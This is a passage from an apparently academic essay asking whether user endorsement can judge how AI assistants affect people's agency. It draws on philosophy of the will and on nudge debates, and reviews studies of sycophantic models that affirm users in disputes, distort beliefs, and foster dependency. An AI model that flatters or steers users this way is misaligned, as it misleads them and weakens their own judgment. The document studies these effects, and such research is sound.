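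Like the unwilling user, Daniel has a first-order desire for help, a conflicting desire to refuse it, and a volition that the refusal should win. The standard therefore flags his use of the assistant, and a developer that acted on his second-order preference would take the help away. If Daniel could choose an assistant's goals in advance, as Laukkonen and colleagues propose, he might well choose to have it tell him to write his own letters. A Pomona College handout has an exercise in which students look for a case like this, where someone would be freer acting on the first-order desire than on the second-order one.

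Frankfurt's account has no obvious way to separate Daniel from the unwilling user, because it doesn't restrict what a second-order volition may be for or how the person acquired it. Watson's account can do better. He describes people who feel compunction about moving away from their family, or an aversion to divorce, only because of their upbringing, and who see no justification for the feeling on reflection. He classes these attitudes with appetites such as hunger, even though people express them in the language of duty. Daniel's contempt for help may be one of them. If Daniel were calmly asked whether his dyslexic nephew should refuse the same help, and he said of course not, that would be some evidence that this kind of self-reliance is not one of his values.

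Daniel might equally say that his nephew should refuse it too. Then the ideal is his own by Watson's criterion as well as Frankfurt's, and anyone who still wants to disregard it needs a theory of flourishing in which accepting help is better than doing without. Supporters of the test have to accept Daniel's answer or give up the claim to be neutral. Accepting it is less harsh than it sounds, because a flag need not lead to a refusal. The assistant can keep reading his post, as he asks, and mention that he seems to hold himself to a rule he might want to examine. Under this standard, it can't treat the unwilling user's second-order preference as decisive and Daniel's as a symptom merely because outsiders find one of them more sensible.

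### Maya, Tomas and Irene

If Maya wished she could stop asking for verdicts on her partner, she would be an unwilling user and the standard would flag the habit. Nothing suggests that she does, and she seems never to have considered the matter, so the standard gives no result for her asking. Her decision to leave him passes, because she wanted to leave and was glad to be moved by that desire. Watson's version gives the same result if her values now support leaving. But her desires and values may agree even if the assistant's verdicts have displaced her own view of the relationship. Watson's introduction to the anthology raises this as a general weakness in Frankfurt's account, with the citizens of *Brave New World* as the example.

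Tomas looks like a willing user because he enjoys the calm, but he has no view on whether he wants to be someone who hands over his difficult letters. We can't reach a verdict under this standard until he forms a view, and he might then either endorse or reject handing them over.

Tomas's lost ability to write alone is a separate matter. Frankfurt distinguishes freedom of the will from freedom of action, which is roughly the freedom to do what one wants, and says that a person can lose freedom of action while the will remains as free as before. Suppose that Tomas came to want to write to his sister himself, and wanted that desire to move him. He might sit down to write and find that he couldn't. His desires would not conflict at that point, and applying the standard would not have revealed the loss while the skill was fading.

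Irene's case poses a different difficulty, because her mistake is in a belief, not in a preference of any order. She wants to protect herself from the plot she believes in, and she wants to be moved by that desire. She also wants to know the truth, and is glad to want it. These preferences are all consistent and reasonable.

Irene's mistake could be restated as a conflict between her conduct and a conditional preference: if there is no plot, she presumably does not want to treat her colleagues as enemies. But her conduct goes against that preference only if there is no plot, and she believes there is one. Searching her desires more thoroughly would not reveal her error. Watson's scheme shows where the error enters, since it derives judgments about what to do from values and factual beliefs together, but it offers no way to detect a false belief by examining the values.

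If Irene instead knew that she was prone to suspicion and wanted not to act on it, her second-order volition would conflict with what she does, and the assistant's encouragement would fail the standard. But it would fail because she dislikes being suspicious, and it would fail even if her colleagues really were plotting against her.

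## Informed reflection and whether it brings paternalism back

Irene approves of the assistant that confirmed her suspicions, but only because she believes in a plot that does not exist. An obvious fix is to count what she would approve of if she knew the truth. Most defenders of endorsement as a standard make a change like this. This helps in Irene's case, but it may let someone else decide what is good for her, which the test was meant to prevent.

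The argument that the test is not paternalistic has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A theory of flourishing replaces a person's judgment about their own life with somebody else's.
2. The endorsement test uses only the person's own standards.
3. So the test is not paternalistic.

The claim about theories of flourishing is too broad. A theory replaces a person's judgment only when someone applies it over their objections. A friend who thinks that courage matters can tell Tomas so and leave the decision to him. Some theories also take the person's agreement into account. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, for example, held that nothing improves a life unless the person living it endorses it. Supporters of the test can accept this correction, because a developer could easily apply a theory over a person's objections.

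The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because an intervention can appeal to a person's own goals and still be paternalistic, as nudges are. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, adopts a definition that fits such cases, on which a government acts paternalistically when it means to correct a failure in someone's judgment for that person's own good. A developer would be doing much the same if it stopped writing Tomas's letters because he would, on reflection, want to stay able to write them. The argument therefore shows at most that the test avoids strong paternalism. That would still be worth having, but it depends on whether the standards a person would hold on reflection are really their own.

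### From actual to informed approval

People's actual wants are a poor guide to what benefits them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. People can also fail to want things that would benefit them. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though they would love it.

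In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at the right moments. If Irene kept looking at the old mailing list that explains why she missed the meetings, her wish to protect herself from a plot would presumably fade. Brandt wanted the process to be free of values, so he excluded evaluative language and the influence of anyone's prestige. An assistant that calls Maya's partner "toxic" is therefore not helping her reflect in Brandt's sense. But the process removes only desires that respond to information. Daniel's contempt for people who need help may survive any number of facts about dyslexia, and Brandt's test would then count it as rational.

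Full information also changes the person who has it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, discusses the view that something is good for me if I would desire it with full information about it. I may also need to know about the alternatives, be clever enough to understand them, have experienced the lives they lead to, and reason well about means to my ends. An uneducated labourer who met all these conditions might have learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems. His desire for a hard problem would then reveal little about what is good for the labourer as he actually is.

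Peter Railton's ideal adviser account avoids this difficulty by defining a person's good as what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want, given that self's situation. The mathematician can see that theorems would bore the labourer and recommend something else. A fully informed Tomas might write beautifully and need no assistant, but he would be advising the Tomas who has a sick father, a history of quarrels with his sister and twenty minutes before work.

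### One adviser and many possible lives

Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this approach is unworkable, and Connie Rosati published a related critique a year later. Both doubted that a single informed self could compare all the lives open to a person.

Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, illustrates the problem by comparing a choice of ice cream with a choice of how to live. Choosing peach over licorice leaves a person's tastes unchanged. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means developing or suppressing the sensibilities needed to appreciate each life. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that no settled personality remained to prefer one of them.

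*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post that the pseudonymous crazy88 co-wrote for the forum LessWrong, sets out Sobel's objections to the amnesia model, in which the adviser lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. Remembering a life from a very different outlook is unlike living it, and the procedure might drive the adviser mad. An adviser used to perfection might also conclude that the actual person, whose existence is so limited, would be better off dead. And since a person's outlook changes over time, there would be a different adviser for each moment, with no obvious way to settle their disagreements.

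The post applies these objections to "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. One possible answer is a parliament, an idea borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the AI would simulate versions of a person from different times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade. The post suggests that this could work as an estimate of what someone values, even if it fails as a definition of value. It acknowledges that somebody would have to choose the members carefully, because a random selection might let insane versions of the person decide the vote. Yudkowsky added in a comment that having lived a life does not always make a person the right judge of it. A version of him addicted to heroin would strongly favor taking it, and he did not want that opinion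 to count as a reason to give him any.

Rosati's other objection is about authority. The adviser needs empathy to understand how much it hurts friends when someone freely points out their faults, and the actual person may lack that empathy. That person may then care as little about the adviser's wishes as someone who hates chocolate cares about what an imaginary double who loves it would order. According to Shemmer, Rosati was unsure how far this objection goes. She allowed that the informed standpoint can have authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made the person seek it.

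These objections are weaker against modest versions of the test. Norlin points out that they apply to accounts that require knowing everything, and that even Rosati might accept an account limited to what the person is capable of knowing. Irene needs to be calm and to see a mailing list, but she doesn't need to have lived every possible career. Maya's case is harder because staying and leaving could make her into different people, each content with the choice she made.

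Railton's adviser also needs a motive. Shemmer notes that an adviser who wanted leisure for himself and hard labour for his actual self might be perverse. Stipulating that the adviser is benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means intending to promote someone's well-being, which the adviser was supposed to define. Shemmer instead appeals to autonomy, and requires that someone whom the actual person has good reason to trust could see the justification for the advice. Otherwise, he writes, it "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition". This requirement is sensible for an assistant too. If nobody Tomas has good reason to trust could see why he should write his own letters, the system should not insist on it in his name.

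### A reason to idealise

David Enoch's objection, which Sobel discusses at length, applies to modest idealisation as well. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, a new battery could not make it more accurate. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for them, it is unclear why anyone should correct those desires first. Enoch suspects that people who do so are relying on an independent idea of the right answer.

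Sobel replies that information gives the person a more accurate idea of what each option would be like. An ice cream company testing which flavour people like best might have them cleanse their palates between samples and vary the order of tasting. It can run the test without anyone knowing which flavour is which, so nobody needs a prior view about the right answer. Enoch disagreed in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

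Sobel's reply seems to me to defend some conditions well and others not at all. Showing Tomas his old letters beside the new ones helps him see what he is choosing between, but requiring him to judge as a courageous person would doesn't help him see this. The ice cream test also suggests a safeguard, which is that a developer could set the conditions for reflection before learning which ones produce the verdict it wants.

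Joe Carlsmith, who later helped write Claude's constitution, has doubts about reflection even under well-chosen conditions. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he says his best guess is something like the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of them would value. But he worries that this view is circular, leaves too much undetermined and makes people passive about their own values. He concludes that, without strong empirical assumptions, it is poorly suited to provide a privileged and authoritative standard.

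### The dilemma and Berlin's warning

A developer therefore has to choose how much to build into reflection. If the conditions are thin, bad cases pass. Give Maya accurate information about relationships and an hour to think, and she may well still approve of the nightly verdicts, since she has spent months learning to see her partner through them. If the conditions are thick, the developer can get the answer it expects. It might require that Maya reflect as someone who values patience, or who has a healthy idea of love. At that point the verdict comes from the developer's theory of flourishing, with an imaginary Maya to deliver it. (Some definitions of adaptive preference rely on such a theory openly.)

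Somebody must also predict what Maya would say if she were informed, and may then act on that prediction while the actual Maya objects. A developer with the right standard could still predict badly, and even an accurate prediction might not give it the authority to overrule her.

Isaiah Berlin warned against this combination in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". He described how political thinkers divide a person into a "real" self, which is rational and knows its true purposes, and an everyday self full of ignorance and passion. Rulers who claim to speak for the real self can then ignore what people actually want, and even oppress them in the name of their freedom. Berlin allowed that coercing someone for their own good might sometimes be justified, but he objected to denying that it is coercion on the grounds that the person has willed it without knowing.

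The argument for the test involves a similar step if it relies on counting a prediction about the informed Maya as her own decision. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out that step. A refusal to discuss her partner may be good for her, and she may later be grateful for it, but she is asking for a discussion today. A company that turns down her request cannot do anything comparable to imprisoning her, as the states Berlin had in mind could, but it also overrules her because it thinks it knows better.

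### "As judged by themselves"

Behavioural economists have argued about the same problem with nudges. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote that their policies should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden thinks they switch between two meanings of the phrase.

A person's judgments can mean the judgments they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This definition covers almost any policy, but Sugden finds little of the person's own judgment in it. He notes that Thaler and Sunstein identify no particular mistakes in the reasoning of people who are obese. They infer a mistake because they take it as obvious that obesity is bad for people. Removing errors also need not reveal a single underlying preference, because a person who made no errors might still choose different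 food when a cafeteria changed its display.

The other meaning is a failure of self-control that the person admits. When Thaler took a bowl of cashews away from his dinner guests, they thanked him. They clearly wanted to be steered, but Sugden thinks such cases are much rarer than supporters of nudging assume. He imagines asking Jane, who is overweight, why she chooses cake over fruit. She would be admitting a failure only if she said that she can't resist it. She could just as well say that her grandparents were fat and lived to a great age, that experts keep changing their advice, or that extreme old age doesn't appeal to her.

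Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied that he and Thaler had never meant the phrase to rebut the charge of paternalism. They embrace a mild paternalism about means, and the phrase limits what that paternalism may do. He compares it to a GPS device, which is supposed to find a better route than the driver would but leaves the destination to the driver. He sorts nudges by the state of the person's preferences. Luke wants to take his heart medicine, forgets, and is glad of his doctor's text messages. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and graphic warnings help him do it. Mary has no prior view about health insurance and likes whichever plan her employer enrols her in, whether it is the cheap Bronze plan or the expensive Gold one.

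Mary will judge herself better off whichever plan her employer chooses, so her judgment cannot settle which one it should choose. Sunstein accepts that somebody must then look into her welfare directly, or find out what informed people choose when they have to decide actively. He is also uneasy about relying on approval that a nudge has created, and quotes the end of *1984*, where Winston Smith comes to love Big Brother.

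In his rejoinder, *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), Sugden questions whether approval after a nudge is stable. Another of Sunstein's characters, Thomas, agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. Sugden imagines that, shortly before the operation, Thomas reads a website that stresses the risks and wishes he had refused. If Thomas's judgment depends on the framing, it cannot determine which framing he should have had.

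They also disagree about how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70 percent said yes. Sugden objects that almost anyone could find such an issue in their life, and that the question began by saying that "many people" believe they have one, which is itself a nudge. He suggests looking at who uses devices that restrain them. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, a "panic button" was locking about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one user in 900. This probably undercounts regretted gambling, since someone who cannot stop may also fail to press the button. Neither figure measures how many people want help resisting an AI assistant.

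Sugden seems to be right on the main point, and Sunstein concedes most of it. A person's own judgment can guide an intervention when they have a settled aim, as Luke does. Maya is more like Mary or Thomas. An assistant that took her partner's side every evening might have left her just as satisfied with staying.

Another question is who decides what counts as a mistake. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) argues that regulators should presume in favour of people's choices about their own lives, provided those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias. Someone has to judge whether a choice meets those standards, and Liscow and Markovits point out in *Democratizing Behavioral Economics* that economic experts are deeply unrepresentative of the public in demographics and policy views. The staff of an AI company are unlikely to be more representative.

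### Asking instead of predicting

A defender of the test could have the assistant ask the user instead of predicting the answer. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, develops this reply for AI advisers that help users live by their own values. The adviser would keep one model of who the user is and another of who they want to become, and give advice that narrows the gap between the two.

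Lang calls the main difficulty the Anchoring Problem. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian who wants to become vegetarian again asks an adviser whether to eat the meat a generous host has cooked. The adviser reminds him of his aim, and he replies that he no longer cares about it. The adviser may have misunderstood him from the start, he may have changed his mind, or he may be giving in to temptation and disowning his values to excuse it. The adviser may block a real change if it "drops anchor" and holds him to his old values, but it may indulge a passing weakness if it "chases the horizon" and accepts whatever he says now.

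Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. The adviser might ask what has changed, how the user felt when it reminded him of his aim, and whether he has overcome similar difficulties before. It would demand a better explanation for a sudden, large and poorly motivated change than for a small one. The user has to make it credible that his new values are his own, but he does not have to prove that they are good. If he does not make this credible, the adviser does not update its model of him, but it does not coerce him or veto his choice either.

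Co-reasoning improves on guessing because the user takes part in the judgment, and Lang is right that some choices are for the person to make and that no adviser could discover them in advance. But co-reasoning is not neutral, because Lang accepts that the adviser needs a theory of weakness of will and of how values change, and that users cannot personalise that theory. An adviser with a different theory might accept the vegetarian's explanation at once.

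The rule about sudden changes also works better for the vegetarian than for Tomas, whose habits changed so gradually that he never had to explain them. An assistant that shifts someone's values slowly could pass every check along the way. Asking has its own risks, as the wording of Sunstein's survey suggests. Lang acknowledges that people may accept false claims about themselves from a machine they think knows them well. He recommends that advisers keep to factual statements and minimally biasing language unless the user wants something else.

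One way out of the Anchoring Problem is to let the person living the life judge it. Krister Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while leading it, not on how they would feel about it if they weren't. That would favour the contented Tomas over his earlier self, who would have been dismayed. But Bykvist is writing about well-being, and Tomas could have a good life while playing less part in his own decisions than before.

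### Judging only the assistant, or correcting only facts

Defenders could also narrow the test so that it governs only what the assistant does, not how the user lives. An assistant that has heard only Maya's side and declines to call her partner manipulative is refusing to make a claim it has no good grounds for, which does not interfere with her. Similarly, people do not usually call an accountant paternalistic for refusing to sign off on figures she hasn't seen.

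Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a broader version of this idea. They argue that it is unclear what it would mean to align a system with a person's preferences once those preferences change or conflict. They would instead align general-purpose assistants with the ideal of a good assistant, using standards negotiated by everyone with a stake in the matter. This avoids choosing between an earlier and a later self, but the standard is no longer Maya's own endorsement, and she may reject what the others agreed. The narrower test also does little to help Tomas, whose assistant writes honest, competent letters exactly as he asks.

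Another restriction is to correct only factual errors. This works well when people already have an aim and lack information. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of New York City court summonses for minor offences, which 47 percent of recipients failed to obey. Researchers redesigned the form to make the time and place easy to find, and the rate of missed appearances fell by 7 percentage points. Some people had evidently been missing court without deciding to. Ludwig and colleagues show that a language model can produce a similarly clear summary of a summons, though they did not test its effect on attendance.

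Irene would benefit most from this restriction, since the assistant could tell her that a late reply and a changed password are weak evidence of a plot. It could tell Maya, just as truthfully, that it has heard only one side. But facts and values are often hard to separate. Calling someone "manipulative", for example, both describes and condemns them. The choice of facts matters too. In an example from Sunstein, Jonathan likes talking on the phone while he drives, until vivid warnings change his mind and he cannot imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings were presumably accurate, but somebody chose which facts to make vivid.

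With both restrictions in place, the test is much less open to the charge of paternalism. It also protects people from much less.

### Reflection now and reappraisal later

Ludwig and colleagues are more optimistic about what AI can do here. They want algorithms to act as "thought partners" that bring people closer to reflective equilibrium, a term they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls. For them it means the choice someone would make after carefully considering all the information they could feasibly have at the time. If *D*(*X*) is what a person chooses in circumstances *X*, and *D*\*(*X*) is what they would choose in reflective equilibrium, their error is

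*ε*(*X*) = *D*(*X*) − *D*\*(*X*)

Someone who saves $200 a month but would save $300 after careful thought has an error of −$100. Respecting every choice assumes that such errors are close to zero. Nudging everyone to save more assumes that everyone saves too little, but a person facing eviction may need to save less. Ludwig and colleagues want to reduce each person's error, whether that means saving more or less.

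Their model is Save More Tomorrow, a scheme in which workers discussed retirement saving with a consultant. Of the 315 employees the organisers approached, 286 wanted the help. Among those who met the consultant, 28 percent raised their savings at once, 56 percent chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16 percent declined to raise them. The results show that people welcome advice and use it differently, but not that anyone arrived at *D*\*.

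To measure that, Ludwig and colleagues suggest showing a small random sample of users other framings and arguments. If a user's choice doesn't change, it is more likely to be in equilibrium. They call the method imperfect, and for agency loss its flaws are serious. Thomas would fail the test because he changes his mind when he reads a different website, but the result would not show which choice was right for him. Irene would pass because she treats every counterargument as part of the plot.

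Under Ludwig and colleagues' definition, a decision also does not become a mistake because the person's preferences later change. Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*, finds this too extreme. He imagines a seventy-year-old who, after time and experience, no longer endorses a choice that once passed his reflective test, and he doubts that the immediate endorsement should automatically outrank the later view. Ludwig and colleagues mention a survey in which more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more. Such regret may be evidence of a mistake at the time, but it could also reflect older people's different preferences, which should not count under the definition. Nagaraj asks for a principled rule to balance considered preferences against limited grounds for intervening when errors are predictable, but he does not propose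 one.

Nagaraj did try a simulation in which two AI agents chose between a practical car and a luxury one. He biased one agent towards the luxury car, against its own reflective preference. A general message in favour of practicality did not overcome the bias, but prompting the agent to reconsider its own values did. He calls this a finger exercise. He had specified the agent's considered preference in advance, which nobody can do for Maya.

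Nagaraj's point about ownership matters more for people like Tomas. Ludwig and colleagues define reflective equilibrium by the outcome of a decision and allow an algorithm to do much of the reflecting. On that definition, an assistant could give Tomas exactly the letter he would have chosen after long thought, without his thinking about it at all. But Nagaraj cites evidence that people value outcomes more, and regret them less, when they own the process that led to them, which is a reason to keep Tomas involved. This effect also makes regret harder to interpret. Maya feels that leaving was her decision, so she may regret it less even if an assistant did much to shape it.

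Tomas's own reappraisal would come too late to guide the assistant, so the nearest substitute is what people who spent years with a similar arrangement now think of it. But most of those people had different families and different reasons for wanting help.

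## What users approve of and what they regret

Few researchers have asked people who spent years with an arrangement like Tomas's what they think of it now. Researchers have instead measured similar reactions, all of them actual rather than predicted: a rating straight after a conversation, regret that a user volunteers, a report some weeks later on whether advice helped, a wish to keep talking to an AI, and a feeling of having become more capable. But these measures often disagree, and the same person can pass one and fail another within a month.

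### Ratings straight after a conversation

People like an assistant that takes their side, even in quarrels where outsiders think they were wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, as published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged at fault in a dispute, and read a reply that either defended that person or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a model for eight rounds. The researchers had set the model to either affirm or disapprove of what the person had done.

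After the live chat, people who had used the affirming model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who had used the critical one, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The affirming model's users also rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were about 13 percent more inclined to use it again. Three quarters of the messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute after a critical reply contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with half of those written after an affirming reply.

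Participants gave this approval in the moment, and some of it rested on a mistaken belief that the adviser was impartial. They often described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". When the researchers attributed the same text to a person or to an AI, participants trusted it less if they thought it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much.

The experiments had no neutral model, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the preference may therefore be a dislike of criticism. In the live chats, nobody outside the conversation judged who had been at fault, so some of the people who felt more justified afterward may have been right. Nobody asked participants a month later whether they were glad of the advice.

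Ratings from ordinary use follow the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. The researchers couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Anthropic also cautions that people who leave ratings may be unusual and tend to do so when an answer is notably good or bad.

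Such ratings matter partly because developers use people's preferences to train a *preference model*, a program that scores an assistant's possible answers and so shapes what the assistant learns to say. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude generate 3,600 conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer, and collected 32 answers to each. They then used the preference model to select the top-scoring answer from larger and larger sets of these answers. If the model strongly favoured disempowering answers, they would have become more common among the selected answers as the sets grew, but their share changed little.

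Training on this preference model would therefore probably not make the problem much worse, as training on raw thumbs-up ratings might, but it wouldn't remove the problem either. The prompts were artificial, and the grading model was inconsistent. It sometimes treated two answers with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase like "but you know best". It is an open question whether such a phrase protects anyone's judgment.

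### After people have acted

Sharma and colleagues drew their main sample of about 1.5 million conversations from a single week, 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The second model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, though that is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

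They also looked for signs of *actualised* distortion in the conversation, where the person had adopted a false belief, made a judgment at odds with their own values or acted in a way that did not reflect those values. The first two rows of the table come from the December sample and the last two from the rated conversations.

| | Beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential | About 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 | About 1 in 6,000 |
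| Actualised distortion | 0.048% | None found | 0.018% |
| Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Above average | Above average | Above average |
| Approval where distortion was actualised | Above average | Below average | Below average |

The percentages amount to roughly 720 conversations about beliefs and 270 about actions. These shares are small, but if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also varies by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

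The last row of the table matters most for the endorsement test. People who had sent messages that Claude wrote or coached them to write often regretted it, sometimes instantly. One complaint was that it had felt "like playing someone else's game". Many had written to a romantic interest, a former partner or a relative, and the message had led to a rejection or a worse quarrel. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them. Some had ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble because of those beliefs, but they thanked Claude and rated the conversations well.

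### Why regret detects some losses and misses others

If Tomas's assistant writes something cold to his sister, she may tell him that it didn't sound like him, and he can compare her reaction with what he meant. Irene's colleagues also react to what she does, but she interprets their reactions through the belief in question. If she accuses someone and an awkward silence follows, she takes it as further evidence of the plot. To regret the accusation, she would first have to stop believing in the plot, and by then most of the damage to her beliefs would already be undone. A test based only on regret would therefore work tolerably for Tomas's worst messages but fail for Irene.

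Some of the contrast also comes from the method. The researchers used regret as one sign that someone had acted against their own values. A person who sent a message that misrepresented them, but was pleased with how it went, would seldom have shown such a sign. The finding therefore does not mean that most people who send AI-written messages regret them, and there may be many who, like Tomas, are content. For beliefs, the signs included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which people make while they still hold the belief, so it is not surprising that they gave high ratings.

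The December sample contained no actualised cases for value judgments, but this doesn't show that Maya is unaffected. If the assistant has changed what she expects of a partner, she may not notice, because there is no false fact for her to discover or message to disown. The rated conversations did include some such cases, and their ratings were low, but the signs used to identify them again often included regret, so these were cases in which people had noticed.

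Sharma and colleagues regard their rates of actualised distortion as a probable lower bound, mostly because they could see only one conversation at a time. They would miss the regret of someone who deleted the app in disgust, told a friend about it, or started a new chat the next morning without mentioning what happened. The rates also depend on which assistant people use, and all of the data came from Claude. The accounts of what people said afterwards are based on model-written summaries of around 50 cases each, and the researchers found that these summaries were not always perfectly faithful to the conversations.

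Actualised distortion was more common among users who treated Claude as an authority or were strongly attached to it. These users may be especially slow to blame Claude. Someone who tells an assistant "you know better than me" will probably discount their own misgivings.

### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish *liking* something, which means enjoying it, from *wanting* more of it. The two usually go together, but in addiction they can separate. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they also separate in AI use. The researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the internal activity of an openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions, ranging from a cold, formal one to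 a warm one that joked, claimed experiences of its own and tried to build a relationship, and randomly assigned participants to versions.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. They rated both about equally helpful throughout. A developer that collected ratings only on the first day would have overestimated how much people would like the relationship-seeking versions a month later.

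Wanting, by contrast, increased over the month. Participants reported each week how sad they felt when conversations ended, and this sadness grew, somewhat faster with relationship-seeking versions. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood. At the end, those who had used relationship-seeking versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. A separate group who had talked to the models only once showed no such effect a month later. Participants could finish by saying goodbye to their AI, which took a little time, and 44 percent did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to an AI only once.

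The researchers compared each person's trend in liking the AI with their trend in wanting it. Both rose for 45 percent of people and both fell for 18 percent. Another 14 percent came to like the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23 percent wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. Most of them would probably have shown this pattern with a colder version too, since the warmer versions added only about one such person for every 23 users. Among people who had a warmer version and discussed emotional subjects instead of politics, the figure was about one in 11.

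These people resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but the study does not show that they are unwilling. Sadness when a conversation ends reflects a first-order desire for more of it, and people also miss friends they have no wish to stop seeing. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in good human relationships while attachment deepens. They find the AI case more troubling because the feeling of being understood declined as well, and because a month of use brought no discernible benefit to emotional or social health. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns what people got from the conversations. Someone would have had to tell them about their growing attachment and ask whether they endorsed it.

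### Judgments after days or weeks

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, did ask people to look back. Their 2,302 participants, also in Britain, spent 20 minutes with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Most talked about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. The control group had also received suggestions, about hobbies, and 59.5 percent said they had followed them. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones.

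The researchers then asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point more positively on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, but the difference was the same in the hobby group. Questionnaires on mood and well-being also showed no lasting advantage for people who had discussed their problems.

Retrospective approval of a result, given after enough time to think, is a better measure than an immediate rating, but a participant can still honestly approve of an influence for a benefit it did not bring. Someone who took advice about a difficult manager and now feels better will naturally give the advice some credit, and cannot know whether a chat about gardening might have helped as much. People who tend to follow advice may also tend to report improvement.

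The question also leaves out most of what agency loss is about. Tomas would certainly say that the assistant's letters made him feel better. He might answer differently if asked whether the letters expressed what he meant, or whether he wanted to keep sending them. The study covered one conversation, relied on people's own reports of what they had done, and screened out advice that a separate model classified as harmful, so it provides little evidence about months of heavy use.

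*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial by Google DeepMind researchers, measured regret directly. Its 992 participants discussed their relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The model remembered earlier conversations with one group, had questionnaire-based profiles of the second, and had no personal information about the third. After the last session, the groups did not differ significantly in how much they regretted their decisions or what they had told the model. All three had taken advice from an AI, however, so the comparison tests whether personalisation causes regret, not whether the advice does. Five days may also be too short for people to come to regret a major decision, such as one about a marriage.

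Over those five days, people in all three groups reported feeling closer to the model, finding it more useful and being more willing to take its advice. They also became more accepting of others seeking care and friendship from chatbots and sharing intimate information with them. In the two groups without questionnaire profiles, people became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found a similar shift in choices: after sharing their emotions with an AI, people were more likely to pick an AI over a human next time. Participants in those experiments made that choice immediately after the conversation. In the work by Kirk and colleagues, interest in AI companionship rose with a month of regular use but not after a single conversation. People who look back on an assistant while they are still using it regularly may therefore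 be judging it by expectations they formed while using it.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns about a list of chatbot behaviors, such as encouraging the person to keep talking to it. For each behavior participants had experienced, the survey asked whether a chatbot should act that way. This is a better question because people can hold a view of a practice whatever mood their last conversation left them in.

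### A year later

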